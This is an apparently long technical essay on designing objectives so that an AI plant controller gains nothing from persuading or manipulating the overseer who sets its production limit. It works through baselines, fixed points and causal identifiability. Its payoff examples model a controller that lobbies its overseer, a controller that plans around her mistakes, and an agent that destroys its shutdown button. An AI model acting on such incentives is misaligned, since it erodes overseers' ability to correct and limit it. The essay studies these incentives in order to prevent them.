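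The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring for an overseer who reviews a limit once a year than for one who reviews it the day after reading a report. They also don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an experienced engineer may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test it.

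There is therefore good support for the claim that people are manipulable, but not for the claim that they are stable. The argument for stability depends on people being exposed to competing influences, but a plant overseer may get nearly all her information from one controller. Designers could make her beliefs more stable by giving her a second source and capping the length of reports, but they can't assume in advance that her beliefs will be stable.

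### Telling manipulation from honest argument

Honest evidence and manipulation both affect the overseer's decisions by changing her beliefs, so an objective that removes all effects through her beliefs removes the gain from both. Suppose the plant is safer than she thinks, and the controller can run a month of safety tests and report the results fairly. Testing uses some capacity, so output is 9 under a strict limit and 19 under a lax one, but the results raise the chance of a lax limit to 0.7. The expected output is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 19 = 16, close to the 17 from persuasion. With all effects through her beliefs removed, the tests score 10 and persuasion scores 9, both below the 11 for plain reporting.

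To keep one gain and remove the other, the designers need a definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four elements in existing accounts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They suggest that a person who knows about the system's influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while one who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. Manipulation would then require that the person is at least partly unaware of what the system is doing.

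Covertness is an imperfect guide to which effects to leave out. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept it as a useful proxy but point out that guilt trips can work openly. A controller that reminds the overseer every morning how many jobs are being lost because of her limit hides nothing from her. Truthfulness is an imperfect guide too. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a person off a plane can mention real, recent crashes.

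Intent is hard to establish in a machine, so *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers attributing the designers' intentions to the system or asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Under a foreseeability standard, designers who removed every incentive to influence the overseer could still be responsible for a controller that predictably wore her down with paperwork. Assessing harm requires a view about which changes in a person are bad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that choosing the delicate state hides the same value judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that the choice is an ethical one.

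A more detailed causal model wouldn't remove the need for that judgement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a man called Bob can become a conspiracy theorist if an AI system shows him conspiracy content. He rates being shown it at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him, since the later ratings soon outweigh the first. Most people would call that influence illegitimate, but the same numbers could describe a teenager who hates practising the piano and later loves it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that one may not be able to tell which outcome is right from the formal structure alone.

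### A precedent in research on discrimination

Computer scientists who study discrimination face a similar choice about causal paths. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would stay the same had the person's race or sex been different. This definition excludes every causal path from that attribute to the prediction. *SPARC* (2024) points out that this can be too strict, since some diseases occur mostly in one sex and a medical model should account for that. Kusner and colleagues also give a version that excludes only certain paths, but the analyst has to assume which ones are unfair.

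Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths and leave the choice of those paths to people who know the field. For example, an applicant's sex may fairly affect a hiring decision through a fitness test in construction, but not in accounting. They treat human intuition as the gold standard for judging whether a method is fair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair in graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

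A college admissions example in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the overseer's position. The committee sees each applicant's test score. Race affects the score through academic preparation, which the committee may consider legitimate, and through access to test coaching, which it may not. The score combines the two effects, much as an overseer's belief combines the effects of evidence and persuasion. The calculation can still separate them by changing the coaching while holding the preparation fixed.

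Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that when an admissions policy must satisfy one of several causal definitions of fairness, including the path-specific one, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone who values both academic preparedness and diversity would prefer. Their theorem does not cover objectives for AI agents, but the safety tests illustrate a comparable loss. The owners and a well-informed overseer would both prefer honest tests and a justified lax limit, but the objective rewards improving the process instead.

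The two cases differ in an important way because training pushes a controller towards any path that is still rewarded, including paths the designer forgot to exclude. An analyst who wrongly permits a path leaves some existing discrimination in place, but a designer who makes the same mistake rewards the controller for using that path more.

### Where to cut

The smallest change is to cut only the arrow from the constraint to the reward. The designers might score production as if today's limit still applied, while the overseer's beliefs develop normally and her real limit governs the plant. The controller would then get credit for warning her about the pump. But if she lowers the limit, the plant makes less and the score falls, so the controller gains by persuading her not to lower it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find a similar problem with rewarding an AI system according to a person's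 initial preferences, since the system may steer him back whenever he changes his mind. Farquhar and colleagues note that research on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect anything else. Cutting this one arrow may be enough under that assumption, but the assumption fails here because the overseer's limit affects the whole plant.

Cutting every path from the controller to the overseer avoids the problem, and the designers don't have to classify her reasons. But the controller then gets no credit for honest tests and useful warnings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make this criticism of any objective that judges outcomes by how a person would have changed without the AI, and they include Farquhar and colleagues' proposal. Such an objective does not reward the AI for helping people improve their judgement more than they would have without it.

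Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest allowing a system to influence a person if every version of that person, before or after any change the system could cause, would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. This rule might allow honest safety tests, if the overseer would approve of them both while still cautious and after being reassured. But the rule is so strict that in many of the situations they examine, only inaction satisfies it.

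The remaining option is to split the overseer's beliefs by channel. Nabi and Shpitser use smoking to explain when it makes sense to separate effects this way. Smoking delivers both smoke and nicotine, and a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine. In the plant, an independent laboratory could send test results straight to the overseer, separately from the controller's written reports. The designers would then count effects through the laboratory's results and leave out effects through the written reports. If the results alone gave a 0.6 chance of a lax limit, honest testing would score 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 19 = 15, which is higher than the score for improving the process.

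If the channels can't be physically separated, the designers could correct the overseer's belief in the calculation. Chiappa and Gillam do this for variables that mix fair and unfair influences. Applied to the plant, a simple version of their method would write her belief that the plant is safe as

B = θ₀ + θ₁E + θ₂R + ε,

where E is the evidence, R is the persuasive content of the reports and ε covers everything else about her. Subtracting θ₂R leaves a belief that still reflects the evidence and her own character. Chiappa and Gillam extend the method to more complicated models, but the designers would still have to know how strongly rhetoric affects her. They would also have trouble if it worked by changing how she reads the evidence, because no single term would then contain its effect.

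Either kind of split is vulnerable to selection. A controller that chooses which tests the laboratory runs could pick those it expects to pass. If the results then gave a 0.8 chance of a lax limit, selective testing would score 17 and beat honest testing, even though every result was true. Limiting a channel to facts gives little protection, since the AI persuaders in the opinion experiments were instructed to persuade by providing information. An open channel is therefore defensible only if someone other than the controller chooses the tests and limits how much the overseer receives. The designers must also prevent the controller from influencing the list of open channels. If the overseer can open a new channel after reading the controller's reports, her decision to do so is another approval that belongs in Z.

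## Choosing the human state to assume instead

After deciding which parts of the overseer belong in Z, the designers still need a value to put there. In the plant, that value comes down to one number, p, the chance of a lax limit that the score assumes. The earlier calculations used 0.1, the chance that follows plain reporting. With p left open, the payoff table becomes:

| Action | Score | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
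|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report plainly | 10 + 10p | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| Improve the process | 13 + 10p | 13 | 14 | 22 |
| Persuade | 8 + 10p | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Build spare capacity | 7 + 23p | 7 | 9.3 | 27.7 |

Persuasion scores 5 less than improving the process at every value of p, so no fixed p makes it worthwhile. But the choice between improving the process and building spare capacity depends on p. The two score the same when 13 + 10p = 7 + 23p, which gives p = 6/13, or about 0.46. The controller improves the process below that value and builds spare capacity above it. A badly chosen p can therefore lead the controller to prepare for a limit it will probably never get.

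Farquhar and colleagues give two rules for picking the value. One is that the value must not depend on anything the scored action can affect, even indirectly, because any such link would restore the incentive to influence the overseer. Suppose the designers estimate p from a monthly survey of the overseer's confidence in the plant. If she fills it in after reading the reports, persuasive reports raise p to 0.9 and persuasion scores 17 again.

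The value also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that a training algorithm converges to an optimal policy assume a fixed objective. A value that depends on the policy changes the objective with every update.

### Freezing, forecasting or simulating the overseer

The simplest choice is to assume that the overseer stays as she is. The human state n steps ahead is then

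z̄ = z_t,

where z_t is her state when the controller decides. The designers need only a record of that state, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest the method for cases where they expect little change. In the plant, p is 0 while the limit is strict and 1 while it is lax. Under a strict limit the controller improves the process. Under a lax limit it builds spare capacity, even if the overseer relaxed the limit for a single month and intends to tighten it again.

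Freezing causes a different problem when designers use it in a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward when the world departs from a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also resists changes that it didn't cause. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. A path-specific objective with a frozen overseer gives no such incentive, because it never compares the real overseer with the recorded one. However, the agent may plan for opinions the overseer no longer holds.

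Designers who expect her to change can use a forecast, which Farquhar and colleagues call a state baseline:

z̄ ~ p̂(z_{t+n} | z_t, s_t).

Here p̂ is a rule for how the human state tends to develop from its present value and the plant's present condition. Designers need records of how overseers change over time to construct it. Suppose limits at similar plants have loosened, so the designers start with a 0.1 chance of a lax limit and add three percentage points a month. The chance passes 6/13 in the thirteenth month, and from then on spare capacity scores higher. If those limits loosened because other controllers were lobbying their overseers, the designers have built the effects of lobbying into their baseline. Farquhar and colleagues note that averaging over the actions of a default policy produces a forecast of this type. A forecast based on records likewise reflects whatever policies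 were running at the time.

A policy baseline makes the default policy explicit:

z̄ ~ p_π̄(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t).

The designers choose a policy π̄ that they trust, such as plain reporting, and simulate how the overseer would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires simulating the whole system, including her. This default policy can also influence her. If the company's standard report template plays down minor incidents, p might be 0.5 under "plain" reporting. The objective wouldn't reward the controller for playing down incidents, but the controller would build spare capacity on the assumption that the template had influenced her.

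Farquhar and colleagues compared the three baselines in a simulated content recommender, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The frozen baseline scored recommenders as if users still had their starting preferences. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the policy baseline simulated users who received random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None noticeably reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

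This is mild evidence that a crude baseline is good enough when people change slowly. The simulated users' preferences moved only slightly at each step, so the experiment is a poor guide to cases where an overseer can switch from strict to lax in a single review. The "trusted" policy also picked topics at random, so nobody would deploy it.

### Using the agent's own policy

A default policy may differ so much from the agent's real behaviour that the assumed limit has little to do with the real one. A reply to *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* raises this objection to Armstrong's preset distribution over actions. If the preset actions would never lead anyone to press the shutdown button, the agent is confident that nobody will press it and doesn't check.

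Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, avoid the mismatch by taking the default from the agent's own behaviour. Let d be the agent's distribution over actions and d′ a possible replacement. B is the variable to ignore, here the limit, and C is the outcome. The value of d′ when the agent follows d is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

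The calculation draws one action from d, which determines the limit. It then draws a second action from d′, which determines everything else, with the limit set by intervention. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ has a higher value than d. Such a d is a fixed point because it is a best response to the limits it produces.

Ordinary training lets the limit change with each policy it compares, so persuasion scores highest, at 17. Taylor's rule fixes the limit at what the current policy produces while it looks for an improvement. If the current controller always persuades, p is 0.9 and the best response is to build spare capacity. If it always builds spare capacity, p is 0.1 and the best response is to improve the process. Always improving the process also gives p = 0.1, so that policy is already its own best response.

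The plant has no other fixed point. If d gives persuasion any probability, d isn't optimal, because improving the process instead gains 5 units each time, whatever the limit. Without persuasion, p is 0.1, and improving the process is the single best action at that value.

That result depends on persuasion being the only action that changes the limit. Suppose instead that a visibly better process impresses the overseer, so that improving it also raises the chance of a lax limit to 0.9. Always improving the process and always building are then both unstable, because each makes the other action score higher. An algorithm that recalculated p after every update could switch between the two indefinitely, which is the kind of problem that Farquhar and colleagues' second rule prevents. At the only fixed point, the controller now chooses at random, improving the process with probability 47/104 (about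 45%) and otherwise building. This makes p exactly 6/13, the value at which both actions score the same.

Taylor and Olah use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point always exists once lotteries are allowed. For each distribution d, they consider the set of all distributions that are best responses to d. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, because v_d is an average over the second action. Also, if a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, and their best responses approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some distribution is a best response to itself. Game theorists use the same theorem to show that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Taylor and Olah note that a program for finding Nash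 equilibria can also find a distribution that is a best response to itself.

An agent with four actions and a shutdown button illustrates the rule. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes if no one presses the button, and a separate payoff for shutting down if someone does.

| Action | Button in fact | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
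| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

The real payoffs of the four actions are 0, 5, 0 and 9, so an ordinary maximiser destroys the button, which has the highest payoff. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, no single action is a fixed point. If the agent always shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and the agent would then do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and the agent would then do better to shut down. The agent does worse by pressing the button itself than by shutting down at once, and worse by destroying the button than by making 10 paperclips.

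The solution is to shut down immediately half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The assumed chance of a pressed button is then one half, and both actions have an expected utility of 5. The agent has no reason to press or destroy the button, which is what Taylor and Olah wanted. But its real utility is always zero, because it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips only when someone will. The rule removes the mismatch between the assumed and real chances of a pressed button, but it treats the button as independent of the action the agent draws. Taylor and Olah also had trouble with a ten-step version of the game.

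Farquhar and colleagues count the proposal as a special case of their framework that mostly deals with single decisions. For the plant, the designers can inspect a trusted default before training, which is a practical advantage. A fixed point depends on everything the controller might do and is usually hard to compute, as Taylor and Olah acknowledge.

### What counts as doing nothing

Designers might prefer a default of no action, which appears to spare them from choosing a policy. Krakovna and colleagues assume a "noop" action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. They also mention an alternative in which nobody ever deploys the agent. These two defaults are nearly the same for a newly installed controller, but they differ once people rely on it.

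Suppose the controller has run the plant for three years, and the engineers who used to write the monthly reports have left. If the controller now does nothing, no report arrives. The overseer might be alarmed and close the plant, and then every action scores zero and the objective can't rank them. Or she might take the silence as good news and relax the limit, and then the controller builds spare capacity. If we assume instead that the company never installed the controller, the overseer is more sensible, because she has her own engineers to advise her. But that plant no longer exists, and describing it becomes more speculative every year.

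Doing nothing can cause harm within a few seconds. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has accelerated to a steady speed. If the agent now does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. In the comments, Krakovna explains that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose in a penalty is to avoid penalizing the agent for effects the agent didn't cause.

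A path-specific objective relies more heavily on the default, because the controller plans around the human state that the default produces. If the default leaves the overseer badly informed, the controller plans for a badly informed overseer. One commenter on Krakovna's post suggests training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default, which would help to capture what normally happens. In the plant, this could be a simple program that sends the same sensor readings, alarms and output figures every month, however the overseer reacts. The designers could inspect it easily, and it couldn't adapt its wording to her, but they would still have to decide which readings it sends.

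Carroll, Foote and colleagues also define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, which they acknowledge is difficult to specify in practice. They advise more caution about influence in settings where specifying this policy is especially hard. A plant that can't run without its controller is one such setting.

### Setting the baseline once or at every decision

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen baseline both as the human's state at the start and as the human's state at each new decision. These two baselines give different results once that state has changed.

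In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short one gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent that assumes the person stays put takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues then make the agent act randomly a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When this happens, the assumed position becomes the river, and the agent takes the short path. They argue that designers will often want this, since the agent responds to the world as it is without having pushed anyone on purpose. If the designers had fixed the assumed position at the start, the agent would have kept treating the path as blocked.

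Resetting the baseline has a similar effect in the plant. If the controller accidentally misleads the overseer and she relaxes the limit, the next month's calculation starts from the lax limit, and the controller begins to benefit from her mistake. If the baseline were set only once, the controller would still plan for a strict limit after her mistake, but it would also do so after she relaxed the limit for good reasons. Farquhar and colleagues favour matching the baseline to the real situation at each decision. They say an earlier method for recommenders works poorly over many steps because its assumed world drifts away from the real one.

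Resetting is safe only if the designers score each decision separately. Suppose the limit is strict in January, and the designers score each month under the limit in force at its start but train the controller on the two-month total. If the controller persuades in January, it scores 8 that month. February then starts with a 0.9 chance of a lax limit, so improving the process in February scores 22 on average, for a total of 30. Improving the process in both months scores 13 + 14 = 27, so training favours persuasion.

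The total breaks the first rule because January's reports affect the limit used to score February. Farquhar and colleagues' definition avoids this by keeping the same assumption for every later month when scoring January's action. With a frozen overseer, persuasion then scores 8 + 13 = 21, and improving the process scores 13 + 13 = 26. The baseline changes to February's real limit only when the controller chooses February's action.

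A reset baseline also includes effects that are already under way. In the car example, the agent is penalized for endangering the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so stopping brings no benefit. Suppose the plant controller sets up a weekly bulletin that praises the plant's safety record. It gets no credit for the effect on the overseer that month. But the next month, the bulletins keep arriving if the controller does nothing, so the assumed chance of a lax limit rises. The controller starts to build spare capacity and has no incentive to cancel the bulletins.

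In her post, Krakovna proposes returning to a baseline set at the start, at least where designers can write a task reward that discourages the agent from undoing its own useful work. Otherwise, she suggests resetting the baseline only when the agent completes a rewarded task. The plant's designers might also reset the baseline occasionally, but at an event the controller can't schedule, such as an independent annual inspection. The inspector could then correct the overseer's beliefs before they became the new baseline. Armstrong adds in a comment that penalties with a stepwise baseline are inconsistent over time, which is also relevant to whether an agent would keep such an objective.

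### Whose judgement should count

Choosing a baseline also means choosing which version of the overseer sets the limit in the calculation. She may be cautious now and more relaxed in five years, with or without the controller's help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how they would rate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

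T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person who judges them. Because these reward functions can disagree about the best policy, designers must choose whose ratings count, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count at step t | Main weakness they report |
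|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, θ_t | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, θ_H | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, θ₀ | Can entrench early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve further |
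| Constrained real-time reward | θ_t, but only for policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | θ_t, with no weight on later steps | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | A version θ* that the designers consider correct | Requires a contested choice of θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, compared with inaction | Often allows only inaction |

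The baselines for the plant have close counterparts here. Using the initial reward resembles assuming a frozen overseer, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues classify Farquhar and colleagues' proposal under natural shifts. They also find that periodically relearning a person's preferences may not prevent entrenchment, since someone the system has influenced may confirm the new preferences. The same problem affects a baseline that resets to the overseer's current opinion.

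Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider a simple case with two possible reward functions, where a person can change from the first to the second but not back. They prove that if the person's average rating after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. A short horizon would prevent that, but it can also lead the system to favour clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust.

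Their claim that natural shifts reward can still lead to influence seems to contradict Proposition 1. The claim rests partly on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he won't pursue it without encouragement. An assistant that follows his original preferences encourages him, and he becomes a poet who hates being one and rates the result at −10 at every step.

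The contradiction comes mostly from different definitions. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's new dislike of poetry, so Farquhar and colleagues would call it a side effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how the person develops compared with inaction, even if the change is not a means to anything. A path-specific objective can therefore create an incentive for influence under this second definition even when it creates none under the first.

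The two proposals also differ in the incentives they create. Some outcomes that a person rates highly now may be reachable only if he changes first. In that case, a system that holds only his ratings fixed has an incentive to change him. Farquhar and colleagues' formula removes that incentive because it uses the assumed human state in every equation, including those for how the world responds to him.

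Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to help that is unambiguously good and risk it doing almost nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The examples are small and built to show that each notion can fail, so they don't indicate how often it would fail in practice. The problem may be harder in practice than in the examples, though, because the researchers assume that designers already know every reward function a person could have. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

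In a more recent response, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not necessarily bad, so they would constrain how preferences may change instead of comparing them with a default. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on the whole course of the interaction. One limit concerns "inner coherence", the extent to which short-term wants, goals, identity and values support one another. It requires

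Σ_t γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε,

where D_coh measures the conflict between those layers of preference, s_t is the situation together with the person's beliefs about it, γ discounts later conflict and ε is the most conflict the designers will accept. Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.

The second limit relies on the person's final preferences, as final reward does. An overseer thoroughly persuaded by the controller would probably endorse how she came to her preferences, and they might be coherent. The proposal therefore depends heavily on Kanwal and Tran's other requirements, that beliefs stay grounded in evidence and that preferences be protected against manipulation. They present it as a sketch, without experiments, and designers would still have to choose each measure and threshold.

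Kanwal and Tran separate the system's actions from the structure of the interaction, meaning how the system presents information and asks for decisions, and they leave that structure to designers and institutions. This separation would be useful even with a path-specific objective. In the plant, the company and its regulator could fix the format, length and timing of reports, leaving the controller to fill in the readings. Reports under the default policy would then have the same format as the real ones, so the overseer assumed in the calculation would have fewer reasons to differ from the real overseer.

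## Estimating a value that no experiment shows directly

Whatever baseline the designers choose, they need a value for U(a, Z(ā)), the output if the controller takes action a but the overseer responds as if it had followed the default ā. In any given month the controller either takes the action or follows the default, so a trial can show how the plant performs after the action or what limit the overseer sets under the default, but not both.

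Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. Test drives can answer a question about doing, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Whether hard braking prevented an accident yesterday is a question about imagining, because it depends on how the same drive would have gone without hard braking, and that drive never took place. The path-specific score also belongs to this third layer.

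Using the same overseer twice doesn't solve the problem. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes how this would work in medicine. Researchers would give a patient the default treatment, record the intermediate variable, and then give the same patient the other treatment with that variable held at its recorded value. This works only in the rare cases where the first round doesn't affect the results of the second. An overseer would start the second round having already read a month of reports, and the plant would have changed too.

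### Two models that fit the same trials

Suppose each of a company's many plants has to fill a special order. The controller at each plant can follow the default or take an action, which is to adopt a new production schedule and send glowing reports about it. Under the default, half the overseers set a strict limit and half a lax one, and no plant fills the order. Under the action, every overseer sets a lax limit and half the plants fill the order. The company also runs trials in which head office sets the limit at random. In these trials, half the plants fill the order with the action and none do without it, whichever limit is set.

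Two models fit these results. In the first, each plant has an even chance of filling the order, regardless of its overseer. In the second, a plant fills the order exactly when its limit matches the one its overseer would have set by default. This could happen if plants with stricter overseers had older equipment, which can handle the new schedule only at low volume, while the others had newer equipment that needs high volume.

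| Situation | Success in the first model | Success in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Default, any limit | 0% | 0% |
| Action, overseers choose (all lax) | 50% | 50% |
| Action, head office sets a strict limit | 50% | 50% |
| Action, head office sets a lax limit | 50% | 50% |
| Action, each overseer's own default limit | 50% | 100% |

The last row is the path-specific value, which no trial of the action and the limit measures. It is 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second. A third model, in which plants succeed exactly when the two limits differ, fits the same trials but gives a value of 0.

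The earlier calculations for the plant multiplied the output under each limit by the chance of that limit under plain reporting:

E[U(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_z E[U(a, z)] P(Z(ā) = z).

This is Pearl's mediation formula. Here it gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is right for the first model and wrong for the second. The exact expression replaces E[U(a, z)] with E[U(a, z) | Z(ā) = z], the average over only those plants whose overseer would have set z by default. The two expectations are equal if U(a, z) is independent of Z(ā). This is a cross-world assumption because it relates an outcome under the action to the limit the overseer would have set without the action.

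### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

A structural causal model with independent noise terms implies this independence whenever the action and the limit are the output's only causes in the graph. Pearl's approach relies on such models. Robins and Richardson prefer a weaker model, which assumes independence only between variables that could occur together in one world. The weaker model doesn't justify the mediation formula.

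Some have argued that it is hard to imagine realistic cases that satisfy the weaker model but not the stronger one. Robins and colleagues respond with two hypothetical studies of river blindness. One is a randomised trial of the drug ivermectin, in which a clinic treats a harmful immune reaction that the drug sometimes causes. Outside the trial, villagers can buy the drug from local shops but have no clinic.

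Some villagers are more willing than others to accept treatment. Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes the drug, but it affects eyesight only through the drug. Inside the trial, it affects eyesight through use of the clinic, but it doesn't affect who receives the drug. There is therefore no setting in which it affects both who gets the drug and, by a separate route, eyesight. Researchers who recorded only trial membership, drug use and eyesight would therefore find no confounding, even if they randomised the first two.

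Suppose they want to know how villagers would fare with a clinic if they took the drug as they would have without one. Readiness affects both how villagers fare with the clinic and whether they take the drug without it, so the mediation formula can give the wrong answer. The age of the equipment has the same role in the second plant model. It affects the limit but not success under the default, and success but not the limit under the action.

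A defender of the stronger model can reply that equipment age is a common cause and should be in the graph. Robins and colleagues accept that a graph with a hidden common cause would be correct under either model, but they point out that analysts who left it out would see no sign of the mistake in their experiments. To avoid this mistake, the plant's designers can look for anything that could affect the overseer under one policy and the output under another. If they record the age of the equipment, they can run the trials separately for old and new plants and see the second model's value of 1.

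### The recanting witness

Independent noise is enough when the overseer learns about a single action only through reports. It isn't enough when she also inspects the process and the designers want to leave out that route as well. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which effects experiments can determine. They proved that, in a model with independent noise, the full set of possible experiments determines the path-specific effect of X on Y if and only if the graph contains no "recanting witness". This is a variable W, other than X, with three properties:

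- A permitted path leads from X to W.
- A permitted path leads from W to Y.
- Another path leads from W to Y that is not permitted.

The name compares W to a witness who changes their story, because along one path W has the value that the new action produces, and along the other the value that the reference action would have produced.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose researchers ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The effect they want to estimate includes pneumonia's direct effect on survival but excludes its effect through antibiotics. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, and no set of experiments can answer the question.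 Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

Farquhar and colleagues reverse the theorem's condition, saying that an effect is unidentifiable exactly when no recanting witness exists. Their conclusion about problems with several steps is still correct. They give S₁, the robust state after the first action, as an example of a recanting witness. In the plant, S₁ affects both later output directly and what the overseer finds at her next review. The path-specific objective keeps the first route and cuts the second, which makes S₁ a recanting witness. The same problem arises in any plant whose condition carries over from month to month and influences its overseer.

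The counterexample in Avin and colleagues' proof can be adapted to the plant. Suppose the reactor ends the month either clean or fouled. The default leaves two thirds of reactors clean, and the action leaves one third clean. The overseer inspects the reactor, then sets a lax limit if it is clean or a strict one if it is fouled. The plant fills its next order if the limit is lax or the reactor is clean. To score the action, the designers calculate output using the limit the overseer would set under the default and the reactor's condition under the action.

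In one model, the action reverses the condition of every reactor. Each reactor is clean in one of the two worlds, so the plant always fills the order and the score is 1. In another model, a third of reactors stay clean, a third stay fouled, and the action fouls the rest. Plants whose reactors are fouled in both worlds fail to fill the order, so the score is 2/3. Both models give the same proportions of clean reactors and filled orders in trials. Assuming independent noise between variables doesn't help, because a reactor's conditions in the two worlds share the same noise.

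Avin and colleagues also show that every effect experiments can determine is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. The plant's designers could therefore cut only the arrow from this month's action to the overseer and get a score that experiments can determine. But the controller would again gain from staging a quiet month to improve its operating record. Linear models are an exception to the theorem because their effects add up, so the average doesn't depend on how the reactor's two conditions are paired. The order example isn't linear, because a lax limit makes a difference only when the reactor is fouled.

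### Simulating both worlds

A simulator can run the default and the action with the same noise, so designers can use it to calculate the path-specific score exactly, even when the graph contains a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this and note that designers can assume the necessary independence in a simulated environment.

The exactness applies only to the simulator. A simulator built from the company's trial data could contain either model of the special order, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't show which was right. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) illustrates the general point with Alice, a patient who took a treatment and recovered. No experiment can prove or disprove that she would have recovered without it, so any claim about whether she would have depends on a modelling choice.

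*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) offers a way to make the choice explicit by separating a model's counterfactual assumptions from its predictions about interventions, which experiments can usually test. An analyst can then change the assumptions while keeping the predictions fixed. The plant's designers could score each action under several such models. If improving the process scored highest under all of them, the designers wouldn't need to know which model was right.

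### Bounding the score

When the limit has two values and the outcome is success or failure, Robins and colleagues give the tightest bounds that follow without cross-world assumptions. For the plant, the path-specific value lies between

Σ_z max{0, P(Z(ā) = z) + P(U(a, z) = 1) − 1}

and

Σ_z min{P(Z(ā) = z), P(U(a, z) = 1)}.

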